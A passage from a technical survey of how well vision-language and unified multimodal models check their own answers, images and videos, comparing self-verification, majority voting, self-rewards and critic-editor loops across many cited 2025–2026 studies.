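- Encoding: the visual tokens never contained the detail, perhaps because it was too small.
- Language habits: the tokens contain the detail, but what usually goes with the words outweighs it. *VERDICT* (2026) gives the example of a model that relied on how high kites usually fly relative to streetlights and contradicted what the picture plainly showed.
- Reasoning: the model sees the detail but draws the wrong conclusion. In another *VERDICT* example, a model located a television correctly, then compared it with the people in the room instead of the flowers on the mantelpiece.

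If the encoder lost a detail, the model cannot recover it by looking again at the same tokens, although a close-up of that part of the picture might help. If the error came from following common patterns in text instead of the image, a direct question about the detail may help, because the model is no longer continuing a half-written description. If the error was in the reasoning, the model may not need to look at the image again, since it can redo the argument from what it has already seen.

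Some evidence supports this division. *SAVER* (2026) reviews several studies in which encoders captured information that the language model failed to use. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) had models rewrite statements that contradicted the picture, and concluded that when the models could not repair an error, they probably lacked the visual knowledge to do so.

Direct questions can fail too. *SAGE* (2026) describes a photograph of a sign that reads "Moorgreen Hospital". When asked whether the sign identified the building as Stobhill Hospital, a model gave "yes" a probability of 98.6%. The wrong answer alone does not show whether the encoder failed to represent the letters clearly or the language model failed to use them.

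### Choosing among its own answers

*Aha Moment Revisited* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared self-checking with majority voting in five models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, which other researchers had trained to reason about pictures. Each model wrote four or eight answers to a question, then read them together and chose the best. The tests were 754 geometry problems from GeoQA and 1,000 questions from MathVista, which covers many kinds of visual mathematics. The table shows accuracy with eight answers, including a condition in which the model chose without seeing the picture.

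| Model | GeoQA: chosen with picture (%) | GeoQA: chosen without picture (%) | GeoQA: vote (%) | MathVista: chosen with picture (%) | MathVista: chosen without picture (%) | MathVista: vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-VL-2B | 31.2 | 30.2 | 35.1 | 41.5 | 42.0 | 56.4 |
| R1-VL-7B | 45.8 | 46.2 | 46.9 | 61.1 | 63.6 | 66.0 |
| VLAA-Thinker-3B | 23.5 | 28.0 | 48.3 | 48.4 | 45.1 | 65.6 |
| VLAA-Thinker-7B | 52.3 | 52.9 | 57.7 | 70.5 | 66.2 | 74.0 |
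| VL-Rethinker-7B | 58.9 | 58.9 | 62.1 | 73.9 | 71.4 | 75.6 |

Including the runs with four answers, voting beat having the model choose an answer while seeing the picture in 19 of 20 comparisons. Some of the largest losses probably have little to do with how well the models judge answers. VLAA-Thinker-3B got 44.2% of the geometry problems right with a single answer, so picking at random should have scored far more than the 23.5% it got by choosing. Wu and colleagues explain that the VLAA models tended to solve the problem again instead of choosing. The other three models lost to the vote by 1 to 15 points in the table.

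In Wu and colleagues' 20 comparisons, models checked their answers better without the picture in ten, worse in nine and equally well in one, and the average change was about 0.1 points. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that models check better without the picture. Having the picture didn't consistently help either, which suggests poor grounding, although written solutions often repeat the picture's relevant details and so make the picture less necessary.

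Newer models show a similar pattern. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) had Qwen3.5-27B write eight answers to each of 1,837 multiple-choice questions about long videos. At least one answer was correct for 78.8% of the questions, but the majority vote was correct for only 58.9%. When the model watched the video again and chose among its answers, its score almost exactly matched the vote's. It scored only 27.7% when it had to answer without seeing the candidates, so its choices must have depended heavily on them, and it may have picked the most common one.

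Stronger models from other families sometimes beat the vote. On a different video test, Muse Spark 1.1 chose the correct answer 87.2% of the time, compared with 79.2% for the vote. But it scored about one percentage point higher when it answered the questions itself, so the gain came simply from using a stronger model.

Sammani and colleagues compared voting with self-refinement, in which a model rewrites its own step-by-step answer. Across seven Qwen models and five tests, voting scored higher in 34 of 35 comparisons but took at least three times as long. The effect of self-refinement depended on the task. On WeMath, a mathematics test, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 66.0% when it answered directly, 79.4% with step-by-step reasoning and 80.2% after refinement. On RealWorldQA, which mostly tests spatial perception, the same three scores were 77.3%, 74.6% and 71.5%. The researchers also found attention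 to the picture dropped as the reasoning got longer, so a long second answer may be based mostly on the text of the first.

### A case where self-checking beat voting

*When to Rethink* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result. Its models judged one answer at a time and tried again if they rejected it. Averaged over five tests, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 60.5% with a single answer, 61.2% with voting and 63.6% with self-checking. The three methods ranked in the same order for the two smaller models.

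One likely reason is that voting added less than a point here, which made it easier for self-checking to do better. The tasks also differed, and a yes-or-no question about one answer is easier to follow than an instruction to choose from a list. The wording of the checking prompt still mattered. On general questions about photographs, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score ranged from 47.2% to 52.4% across five checking prompts. On questions about tables, its score fell from 52.8% without checking to 51.4% when it wrote and answered three checking questions of its own.

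Their main method, MOTIVE, combines all five prompts. For each answer, the model estimates the probability $p_k$ that the answer is correct under prompt $k$, and the method averages the estimates:

$$s = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} p_k.$$

If $s$ is at least 0.5, the model returns the answer. Otherwise it tries again, up to a total of three answers. The researchers show that if each estimate is right on average, has variance $\sigma^2$ and has a correlation of $\rho$ with the others, the expected squared error of the average of $K$ estimates is at most

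$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right).$$

With five prompts and a correlation of 0.5, the bound is 60% of the original variance, and adding more prompts can't bring it below 50%. If the model has misread the picture, the estimates from all five prompts share that mistake, so the assumption that they are right on average also fails.

MOTIVE raised the average score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 68.6%, but it relies on correct answers as well as self-generated feedback, using them to reward the model's answers and to teach it which ones to accept. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from better checking. Zhu and colleagues report identical scores for the three original models and the versions trained only on answering, on all five tests. Real training would almost certainly have changed some of those 15 scores, so the comparison probably does not separate the benefit of learning to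 check from that of learning to answer.

### Asking about one object at a time

Image descriptions provide better evidence that models sometimes have information they fail to use. In *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 photographs from COCO, a data set with labels for the objects in each picture. In one description, the model mentioned a wall clock that wasn't in the picture. When the researchers asked whether the picture contained a clock, the model correctly said no.

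They repeated this for every invented object and deleted those the model now rejected. The share of descriptions containing an invented object fell from 49% to 36%, and the share of mentioned objects that were invented fell from 14.3% to 9.3%. LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, so newer models may make fewer such errors or detect more of them.

Judging by the second pair of figures, the model rejected only about 39% of the objects it had invented and confirmed the rest. The researchers also used the COCO labels to decide which objects to ask about, so the model never had a chance to reject a real one. The check would probably improve the descriptions overall, but the experiment does not show this.

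Chen and colleagues then trained the model on its own judgments. Their method, OSCAR, tries many continuations of a description, sentence by sentence. The model scores each sentence by the probability that it mentions only things in the picture. It also scores the fluency and consistency of the finished description, but that score counts only if every object mentioned is in the COCO labels. DPO then trains the model to prefer the higher-scoring descriptions.

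After one round, 32.0% of descriptions contained an invented object, down from 49.0%. Most of this improvement required the labels. The figure was 45.6% with only the model's own verdicts on each sentence, and 44.0% with only the score that used the labels. After three rounds of the full method, it was 27.6%. On another test, the model's descriptions covered 45.7% of the objects present, down from 49.6%, so it had also become slightly more cautious.

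Fine-tuning LLaVA on 10,000 descriptions by Qwen3-VL-8B, a better model, raised the share of its responses that included invented content on that second test from 31.2% to 62.7%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the stronger model described details that LLaVA could not see, which taught LLaVA to guess. Accurate feedback can therefore still harm a model that cannot connect it to anything in its own visual tokens.

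### Right answers that ignore the picture

STaR's answer key has a similar weakness when the questions are about pictures. Suppose a photograph shows two people and a camera, and a model answers that they are recording a job interview because it associates cameras with interviews. If the answer happens to be right, STaR keeps the explanation, and nothing in the training teaches the model to use the picture.

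Sharma, Gupta and Sadbhawna (2026), in *Improving Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Perception Verified Self-Training*, therefore check what the model reports seeing as well as its answer. The model writes a caption, then its reasoning and conclusion. A separate model, FG-CLIP, scores how well the caption matches the picture. A text-recognition program reads any writing in the picture, and another model measures how closely the caption agrees with that writing.

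The required scores depend on how much of the picture is text. If text covers 20% of the picture, the caption has to reach 20% of the maximum threshold for text and 80% of the maximum for visual content. Training then has two stages:

1. The model trains on examples in which both the caption and the answer pass.
2. If the caption passes but the answer is wrong, the model receives its own caption as extra text and reasons again. Any attempts that now reach the right answer join the training data.

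The second stage targets reasoning errors, because the model has apparently identified the necessary visual information. The table compares the method with STaR on multiple-choice questions from four subjects.

| Subject | LLaVA-1.5-7B, STaR (%) | LLaVA-1.5-7B, caption check (%) | Qwen2-VL-7B, STaR (%) | Qwen2-VL-7B, caption check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 48.8 | 64.9 | 75.8 | 78.7 |
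| Everyday knowledge | 65.0 | 72.7 | 78.0 | 82.4 |
| Social science | 41.9 | 46.6 | 46.5 | 49.0 |
| Natural science | 53.9 | 58.2 | 66.7 | 68.5 |

The caption check itself seems to help. When Sharma and colleagues kept the same format and used only the first stage, adding the check raised LLaVA's score from 49.8% to 60.7% on language questions and from 62.4% to 69.5% on everyday knowledge. The gains were smaller for Qwen2-VL, the stronger model.

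These results show that filtering out poorly grounded explanations can help, but not that a model can do the filtering itself, because the answers came from an answer key and other programs judged the captions. The check also covers only the caption, so the model may still write an accurate caption and then ignore it in its reasoning.

### Poor grounding or weak checking?

A model that misses its own mistakes about images may have trouble comparing words with pictures, or it may be bad at checking answers against any kind of evidence. Researchers can test this by replacing the picture with a correct description. If the model still misses the mistake, comparing words with pictures was not the main problem.

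Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, ran this test on ten reasoning models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. They began the model's reasoning with a false statement, such as the wrong color for a cap, and let the model continue. They counted only questions that the model could answer correctly without the false statement, both from the picture and from the description.

The models recovered and gave the right answer 50% of the time with photographs and 86% of the time with descriptions. The difference was smaller for charts (69% and 79%) and for mathematics problems shown as images (78% and 87%). A neutral opening sentence did little harm, so the interruption itself was not the cause.

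This is good evidence that grounding is a separate problem. The models could answer the question, so the encoder had captured the detail, and the same models were much better at checking the same claim against text. There were exceptions, including Qwen3.6-35B, which recovered slightly less often from descriptions of photographs than from the photographs themselves. Uncertainty does not explain the failures either, because even on photographs where a model had originally given its answer a probability above 99%, it recovered only 47.5% of the time.

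However, a description also makes the comparison easier, because it may say that the cap is black, which directly contradicts the claim that it is red. The experiment therefore doesn't fully separate poor grounding from difficulty with harder comparisons. Other failures clearly have other causes. *TIM-PRM* (2025) examined 57 reasoning steps that a trained visual checker had misjudged, and attributed 20 of them to perception errors that the checker had missed.

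The model's own description is much less useful. When Sammani and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-32B describe each picture before answering, its score fell slightly on four of five tests and rose by about a point on the other. The description can only include what the model has already detected in the picture, and it may introduce mistakes.

Whether a model rechecks an image can also depend on how it is prompted to look again. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) let models reason about one picture, then replaced it, without telling them, with a similar picture that had a different answer. They also added a sentence to the model's reasoning saying it would check the image again. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking then gave the right answer for the new picture 34.1% of the time, compared with 88.8% when it saw that picture from the start. When a separate user message asked the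 model to look again, accuracy recovered to 85.4%. The model could still see the new picture after its earlier reasoning, but the added sentence did little to make it use that picture.

Making the feedback depend on the picture may not be enough, though. In *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation*, Zheng and Kurban (2026) had Qwen2.5-VL-7B answer questions about slightly altered copies of a picture, such as cropped or brightened ones, and favored answers that stayed the same. On TextVQA, which tests reading text in photographs, this scored 86.2%, compared with 54.4% for an ordinary majority vote. But the majority vote used long answers with reasoning, while the answers about the altered copies were short. Adding the same number of short answers about the original picture instead gave 87.6%.

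The agreement dropped sharply when the researchers cropped out the part of the picture that contained the answer, so it did depend on the picture. Yet choosing answers by this agreement worked no better than asking the same question again. This counts against the idea that feedback is better just because it is more closely tied to the picture, although the researchers used the agreement only to choose answers, not to train a model.

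Training can improve grounding directly. Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned two models on examples whose reasoning starts with a false statement, checks it against the picture and reaches the right answer. On new questions, InternVL3.5-8B recovered from a false opening statement 88.4% of the time, up from 61.1%. A comparison model trained on the same questions with true opening statements reached 69.6%. The trained models also kept more than 93% of their correct answers when the opening statement was true, so they had not simply learned to contradict it. The training examples relied on known answers, but the improvement suggests that the models could already extract much of the visual information they needed and had not learned to use it when checking their own statements.

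## Using a model's reading of images to improve the images it makes

A unified multimodal model, which both interprets and generates images, can in principle grade its own pictures. Suppose someone asks for three apples on a table and the model draws two. If it detects the missing apple, that judgment could guide an edit or serve as a training reward.

### Seeing the missing apple and drawing it

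Finding a mistake in a picture is easier for a model than drawing the picture correctly. To check the number of apples, the model only has to count them and answer in a few words, but when it draws, it has to meet every part of the prompt at once. If a prompt has five requirements and the model meets each one 80% of the time, independently of the others, about 33% of its pictures will meet all five.

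Reading images and making them also depend on partly separate components. Some unified models use one encoder for reading images and another for making them. Others pass the language model's output to a separate generator, which turns random noise into an image step by step.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, tested how much of what a model learns about reading images carries over to making them, and vice versa. They fine-tuned three models on about 100 new or altered associations, such as treating a microwave oven as a rice cooker. Learning an altered association for one task barely changed how the models did the other. A little carried over when the models learned facts they had not known before. A model that gets better at noticing missing objects in images will therefore not automatically get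 better at including those objects in the images it makes.

The researchers also wrote 646 questions that a model can answer either in words or with a picture. For example, one type shows three ducks and two birds and asks the model to swap the numbers. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-5-mini marked correct.

| Type of question | Bagel, words (%) | Bagel, picture (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, words (%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, picture (%) |
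|---|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 88.2 | 58.5 | 94.6 | 62.6 |
| Counting | 17.0 | 8.4 | 19.0 | 1.0 |
| Following edit instructions | 59.2 | 75.7 | 73.4 | 77.7 |
| Reasoning | 35.7 | 5.4 | 61.3 | 30.5 |

The models did much better in words than in pictures on world knowledge and reasoning, but both followed edit instructions better in pictures. Both counted badly in words and in pictures. The counting questions are harder than the apple example, because the model has to count two kinds of object and swap the numbers, but the results suggest that a model may judge quantities poorly.

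Wang and colleagues combine the results into a gap score from 0 to 100, but the score is hard to interpret and the accuracies are more informative. The model Emu3.5, for example, answered 3% of the counting questions correctly in words and none in pictures, yet its gap score was 93.

However, the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can judge its own pictures. A model may correctly name the author of a novel but not notice that its portrait of the author looks like someone else.

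### Scoring a picture and its parts

Jin, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *SRUM*, trained unified models on scores they gave their own pictures. For Bagel, the main model in the experiments, the method works as follows:

1. Bagel draws pictures for prompts from T2I-CompBench, a benchmark that tests combinations of objects, attributes and positions.
2. A separate program, Segment Anything, marks out regions of each picture.
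3. Bagel names the object in each region and scores it from −1 to 1 for relevance and visual quality.
4. Bagel scores the overall layout, and the method rescales this score to between 0 and 1.
5. Training adjusts how Bagel draws, using the stored scores.

Bagel finishes scoring before training begins, so training cannot make its scoring worse. Segment Anything locates objects but does not judge them. BLIP3-o, the other model in the experiments, can locate objects itself.

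Both models draw by gradually removing noise. In training, the method adds noise $\epsilon$ to a picture $x_0$, and the model makes a prediction $v_\theta$ whose target is $\epsilon - x_0$. The training loss has two terms, which combine into

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[(\alpha R + \lambda)\odot\big(v_\theta - (\epsilon - x_0)\big)^2\right],$$

where $\alpha$ is the overall score, $R$ is a map of the region scores, and $\lambda$ is a constant that Jin and colleagues set to 0.5. The symbol $\odot$ means that each part of the picture gets its own weight. A positive weight trains the model to reproduce that part, and a negative weight pushes it away.

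Multiplying the two scores can have the odd effect of teaching the model to reproduce a low-scoring object when the picture is badly composed. An object with a score of −0.9 gets a weight of −0.31 in a well-composed picture with $\alpha = 0.9$, which teaches the model to avoid it, but a weight of +0.23 in a badly composed picture with $\alpha = 0.3$, which teaches the model to reproduce it. No region can have a negative weight when $\alpha$ is below 0.5.

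The scores also can't directly reflect a missing apple, because an absent object has no region to score and the prompt for the overall score covers only layout. Counting nevertheless improved more than any other category on T2I-CompBench, from 70.4 to 78.5 out of 100. One likely reason is that Bagel reasoned about each scene in text before making its training pictures. Even before training, Bagel scored 75.4 on counting when it reasoned this way, so some of the gain may come from learning to match that performance without the reasoning.

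Scores rose by about 5 points for positions, 3.6 for color and 1.6 for texture. Bagel's overall score rose from 82.2 to 86.6 in the standard mode and from 84.5 to 88.4 in the reasoning mode. The rise from 82.2 to 88.4 reported in the abstract combines the effects of training and switching modes. BLIP3-o gained only 1.1 points, and its texture score fell.

Removing the region scores lowered Bagel's result by about a point, so most of the gain did not depend on Segment Anything. On T2I-ReasonBench, which tests prompts that require reasoning, Bagel rose from 43.8 to 46.8 with the full method and to 45.4 when it trained on the same pictures without any scores. About half of that 3-point gain came from training on its own pictures and did not require scoring them.

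Jin and colleagues also replaced Bagel's scores with those of a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B. The larger judge was no better, with a result of 88.0 instead of 88.4. Bagel's scores correlated more strongly with the final evaluator's (0.58 against 0.43), so this is consistent with more accurate verdicts producing larger gains. However, the final evaluator was also a Qwen model, and older automatic measures showed smaller improvements.

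### Predicting the prompt from the picture

A model can also judge a picture without giving it a score in words. If a picture really shows three red apples, the words "three red apples" should be a likely description of it. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multimodal Understanding and Generation with Dual Self-rewards*, use this idea in a method known as SUDER. For a prompt with tokens $T_1$ to $T_L$ and a picture $I$, the reward is the average log-probability of the prompt:

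$$R(I) = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\log \pi(T_j \mid I,\, T_{<j}).$$

Here $T_{<j}$ stands for the tokens before $T_j$. The same idea works in reverse for captions. The model describes a real picture, which needs no caption of its own, in several ways, and each description is rewarded according to how likely the model would be to generate that picture from it.

*Learning to Generate via Understanding* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same reward for pictures. The reward is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which equals $e^{R(I)}$, so with the same model the two rewards would always rank pictures in the same order. Pan, Li and colleagues call their reward "token-level", but each picture gets a single number, which does not show which part is wrong.

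Some prompts are more predictable than others regardless of the picture, but this isn't a problem because both methods compare pictures made for the same prompt. Hong and colleagues sample eight pictures per prompt and train on the best and worst, using a method related to DPO. Pan and colleagues use GRPO.

A bigger problem is that a single mistake lowers the reward less when the prompt is long. Suppose a missing apple lowers the probability of the word "three" from 0.6 to 0.1 and changes nothing else. The geometric mean falls by 16% for a ten-token prompt but by only 4% for a fifty-token prompt. Small differences in how well the picture fits the other words could then outweigh the missing apple. A picture with the prompt written across it might also earn a high reward.

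Pan and colleagues tested whether the reward responds to details by deleting words about number, color or position from the prompt. The reward fell, and it fell most when they deleted words about position. But deleting words also changes how predictable the rest of the prompt is. A better test would keep the prompt the same and change the image, for example by removing an apple.

### Which properties improved

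All three methods have results on GenEval, a benchmark that checks pictures with an object detector and a color classifier, so its scores don't depend on the model's own reading of the pictures. The table shows scores before and after training, in percent. "Color on the right object" refers to prompts such as "a red orange and a purple broccoli".

| Property | SRUM, Bagel | SUDER, Janus-Pro-7B | Pan and colleagues, X-Omni |
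|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 99 → 98 | 97 → 99 | 100 → 100 |
| Two objects | 94 → 94 | 88 → 89 | 94 → 96 |
| Counting | 81 → 83 | 57 → 70 | 60 → 74 |
| Color | 88 → 90 | 90 → 92 | 85 → 92 |
| Position | 64 → 64 | 77 → 82 | 40 → 61 |
| Color on the right object | 82 → 83 | 64 → 71 | 26 → 58 |

The gains were largest in counting, position and matching colors to objects, where the model started out weak. Bagel hardly changed when trained with scores, but training on its own pictures without them lowered its position result from 64 to 59, so the scores prevented at least some damage. We can't tell from the table which reward is best, because the three methods started from different models and Pan and colleagues also used a different set of training prompts.

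The counting gains are for small numbers of objects, such as three benches, and may not extend to harder prompts. On GenEval++, where prompts involve more objects and GPT-4.1 checks the images, X-Omni's overall score rose from 28% to 40%. Its score on prompts that combine position and number rose from 15% to 53%, but its score on plain counting fell from 50% to 40%. Scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests 40 prompts per category, so the drop in counting may come from only four prompts.

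On T2I-CompBench, SUDER improved two aspects of appearance, texture and shape, more than it improved relations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the texture score rose from 0.48 to 0.73 and the shape score from 0.35 to 0.58. The score for spatial relations, such as left and right, rose only from 0.21 to 0.25, and the score for relations that don't involve position, such as one person looking at another, barely changed.

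Training Janus-Pro on captions alone improved its reading of images but lowered its color score for drawing from 0.64 to 0.53. Training on both tasks avoided this loss. Better reading therefore helps drawing only if the model's judgments of images are used to train its drawing. The experiments with altered labels also suggest this.

Pan and colleagues conclude that their method works better when a model's ability to read images is further ahead of its ability to draw them. An earlier version of X-Omni, which read slightly better than the regular version but drew much worse, improved by 138% on GenEval, compared with 19% for the regular version. These percentages exaggerate the difference because the earlier version started at only 21%. Measured by the share of errors removed, the wider gap gave no advantage. The earlier version's score rose to about 50%, which removed 37% of its errors, while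 the regular version removed 41%.

### Editing with a separate critic

A critic can also guide edits without any training. In *Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation*, Jaiswal, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare each picture with its prompt and write an instruction for an image editor. The critic could continue from the current picture, go back to the previous one, start again or stop. The same model also served as a verifier, which picked the best result.

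The researchers compared this with generating the same number of independent pictures and having the verifier choose one. For Qwen-Image, the best editing setup ran two sequences of edits in parallel. On prompts that combined seven additional concepts, it met every requirement 66.5% of the time, compared with 49.6% for independent pictures. The budget includes calls to the generator and editor but not to the critic, so editing used somewhat more computation.

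Improvements again depended on the property being tested. On T2I-CompBench, Qwen-Image gained 13.8 points on positions in depth, 7.1 on other positions and 6.3 on counting, but it gained nothing on color and lost 0.4 on texture. Scores for color and texture were already above 92, which left little room to improve. Human raters preferred the edited pictures 58.7% of the time.

Most of these experiments involve supervision from another company's model, so they provide little evidence about self-generated feedback. The closest case is Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, a generator related to the critic but separate from it. It gained 9.8 points on counting and 6.4 on positions.

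Better critics raised the success rate. On a sample of prompts, it was 66.3% with Qwen3-VL-32B as the critic, 69.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 74.0% with Gemini Pro. But these results do not show how much a perfect critic would add, because the editor may fail to carry out even the best instruction.

### Separating the critic's failures from the editor's

*LEDGE* (Agarwal, Gangrade et al., 2026) measured the two kinds of failure separately by keeping the pictures and the editor fixed and changing only the instructions. It used GenEval because that benchmark records each prompt's requirements and why each picture failed. If a prompt asks for four handbags and the detector finds two, a program writes an instruction to add two more so that there are exactly four. The paper calls these "oracle" instructions because they rely on the benchmark's verdict, which a critic would not have in practice.

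Let $S(I)$ be the GenEval score after editing with instructions $I$, and let $I_C$ and $I^*$ be the critic's and the oracle's instructions. The instruction gap is

$$S(I^*) - S(I_C),$$

which is the improvement available from better instructions alone. The editor gap is the share of failed pictures that still fail after editing with $I^*$.

The experiment used 2,212 pictures each from Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old and fairly weak generator, and the stronger Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The detector rejected 1,324 of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 644 of those from 3.5 Large. The critic was Qwen3-VL-8B, and the main editor was VAREdit-8B. In the table, "fixed" counts failed pictures that passed after editing, and "broken" counts correct pictures that failed after editing.

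| Instructions | SD 1.5 score (%) | SD 1.5 fixed / broken | SD 3.5 score (%) | SD 3.5 fixed / broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2 | – | 72.0 | – |
| Same general request for every picture | 49.9 | 246 / 63 | – | – |
| Untrained critic | 50.9 | 226 / 23 | 74.1 | 59 / 11 |
| Trained critic | 59.4 | 420 / 18 | 76.0 | 109 / 16 |
| Oracle | 64.3 | 512 / 0 | 81.2 | 209 / 0 |

The general request contained the prompt and an instruction to make the picture match it. It fixed slightly more pictures than the untrained critic did, so the critic's diagnoses added little. The critic's main advantage was that it usually left correct pictures alone. The oracle didn't spoil any correct pictures because it never edited a picture that had passed.

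#### What the critic gets wrong

The untrained critic identified the right kind of error and the right object in 39% of the failed pictures. It set aside another 35% as uncertain and approved 12%. The critic was especially unreliable at counting. When the detector had found too few objects, the critic's instructions to the editor were to remove objects 84 times and to add them only 33 times. The detector may have missed some objects, so some of the instructions to remove objects may have been right.

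Agarwal and colleagues then trained the critic on 1,530 other pictures, using labels compiled from the detector's verdicts. The share of failed pictures for which it listed exactly the right corrections rose from 33% to 71%. The training relied on an external check, but the trained critic needed no labels to judge new pictures. It also helped with pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, although it had trained only on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5.

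Because GenEval's prompts follow templates, a critic could learn to guess the usual error without looking at the picture. A rule that always predicted the most common correction for each type of prompt was exactly right on 49% of the failed pictures, better than the untrained critic, but it also edited every correct picture. The trained critic did much better than the rule on position (84% against 44%), which suggests that its judgments there depended on the picture. It did slightly worse than the rule on counting (73% against 76%).

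#### What the editor cannot do

Even with oracle instructions, the editor failed to fix 61% of the failed pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 68% of those from 3.5. In the 1.5 pictures, counting errors were the hardest to fix (19% fixed), followed by errors in position (29%) and in putting a color on the right object (32%). In more than half of the unsuccessful edits, an object that the editor had to add was still missing. A second editor, FLUX.1 Kontext, left almost the same share of pictures unfixed.

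Generating a new image fixed counting failures about as often as editing the original did. Of 58 counting failures in the sample, a single new attempt fixed 15 and an edit with oracle instructions fixed 13. Across all tasks, though, editing fixed 37% of failures and new attempts fixed 16%.

The editor gap may include pictures that the editor could fix with wording different from the oracle's. The general request fixed 81 pictures that the oracle's instructions did not. Together, the two kinds of instruction fixed 593 of the 1,324 failures, or 45%, so at most 55% were beyond the editor. Some of the 81 additional fixes may have been due to luck or detector errors.

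The trained critic's advantage over the untrained one shrinks from 9.0 to 3.4 points after adjusting for human ratings. One person, who did not know which critic had guided each edit, checked 40 apparent fixes from each source and confirmed 80% for the untrained critic, 60% for the trained one and 70% for the oracle. Applying these rates to all the fixes and subtracting the broken pictures gives net improvements of 158, 234 and 358 pictures, respectively. The samples are small, but they suggest that the trained critic had partly learned to satisfy the detector that supplied its labels.

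Jaiswal and colleagues' gains on counting don't necessarily conflict with these results. They used stronger editors and many rounds of editing, while LEDGE allows one edit. They also scored the pictures with language models, while LEDGE uses a detector.

### Damage that judges overlook

Repeated editing can lower visual quality even as the picture comes closer to the prompt. In *Banana100* (2026), Tang, Arunshankar and colleagues asked Nano Banana Pro, a Google image model, to copy a picture exactly, then copy the copy, for 100 steps. Noise was obvious after 5 to 10 steps, and asking the model to remove it did not help. Three other image models had similar problems. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026) also deals with artifacts that build up over five edits.

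The researchers then scored the copies with 23 automatic measures of image quality that need no clean original for comparison. Of these, 21 rated at least some of the noisy copies better than cleaner ones. On one picture, the BRISQUE score, where lower is better, fell from 34.1 for the clean original to −9.8 after 20 copies. Each of the 21 worked for some pictures and failed for others. The other two, which are recent and use large vision-language models, rated the copies correctly throughout, so a model can detect this kind of damage when its task is to look for it.

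In the published summaries of Nano Banana Pro's reasoning, the first comment on noise came only after 20 to 37 steps on average, depending on the picture. But the task was to copy the picture, so the model may have detected the noise before commenting on it.

Its self-checks also failed on a version of the apple example, in which Tang and colleagues asked it to add one apple to a table at each step. In one run, the model correctly counted seven apples in its summary and confirmed that there were now eight, but the picture still had seven. After making this mistake three times in succession, the model added a whole row of apples.

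Most of the rewards and critics above would not detect gradual damage either. SUDER's reward depends on how well the prompt can be predicted from the picture, and "three apples" may be as easy to predict from a grainy picture of three apples as from a clean one. GenEval checks objects, numbers, colors and positions but not noise. SRUM's region scores include visual quality, but Jin and colleagues did not test them on this kind of damage. Jaiswal and colleagues' critic could start again from a fresh picture, which at least removes the accumulated damage.

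### Whether the judge or the editor is the limit

In editing loops, the editor is a larger obstacle than the critic, at least with the editors in LEDGE. On pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, replacing the untrained critic's instructions with the oracle's fixed another 286 failures but left 812 unfixed. With better editors, the critic's mistakes would matter more.

Training needs the model to draw the right picture occasionally and a judge to rank it above the wrong ones, but it doesn't need an editor. Stable Diffusion 1.5 placed objects correctly in only 4.5% of its pictures for position prompts. If every prompt were equally hard, eight attempts would include at least one correct picture 31% of the time. Training could reinforce those correct pictures if the judge could identify them, even where the editor could not have moved the objects.

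The GenEval gains suggest that current models can judge positions, small counts and whether a color is on the right object well enough to learn from their own judgments, although some models do this better than others. Larger or mixed quantities are a poor choice for self-training because models often miscount them both when reading images and when generating them. Some models can also recognize visual noise, but the usual rewards don't make use of that ability.

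## Judging motion and physics in generated video

A model judging a generated video has to check everything it would check in a still picture, and also how the picture changes over time. Objects must continue to exist when something hides them, events must happen in the right order, and motion must obey physics. Judging models usually receive only some of the frames, so they can miss what happens between them.

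### A ball that falls the wrong way

Suppose a ball in one video drops 125 cm in half a second, which is about right for Earth's gravity. In another video, the ball falls the same distance in the same time but at a steady speed. The table shows how far each ball has fallen.

| Time (seconds) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct fall (cm) | 0 | 5 | 20 | 45 | 80 | 125 |
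| Steady fall (cm) | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 | 125 |

Each frame in either video looks fine on its own. The error appears only in the distance covered between frames, which should grow from 5 to 45 cm but stays at 25 cm. At two frames per second, a judge would receive only the start and the end, where the two videos match. The plausibility judge in *WBench* (2026), a benchmark for interactive video models, samples frames at that rate.

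Even with every frame, acceleration is hard to measure, because a video rarely reveals the ball's true size or whether the action is in slow motion. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, avoid this problem by comparing two objects in the same scene. For balls dropped from heights $h_1$ and $h_2$, the fall times must satisfy

$$\frac{h_1}{h_2} = \left(\frac{t_1}{t_2}\right)^2,$$

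so a ball dropped from four times as high should take twice as long at any scale or frame rate. If $a$ and $b$ are the two sides of the equation, the score is

$$S = 1 - \frac{|a-b|}{|a|+|b|}.$$

If both balls fall at the same steady speed, the higher one takes four times as long. The two sides are then 4 and 16, which gives a score of 0.4. None of the six video generators in the study scored above 0.42 overall, although all scored around 0.8 on VBench, a common measure of visual quality.

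### How well judges detect physical errors

Vision-language models are often poor at detecting such errors. Thozhiyoor and colleagues used a physics simulator to make videos that either obeyed or broke these relations. Of four models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best was right 67% of the time, and most were close to chance.

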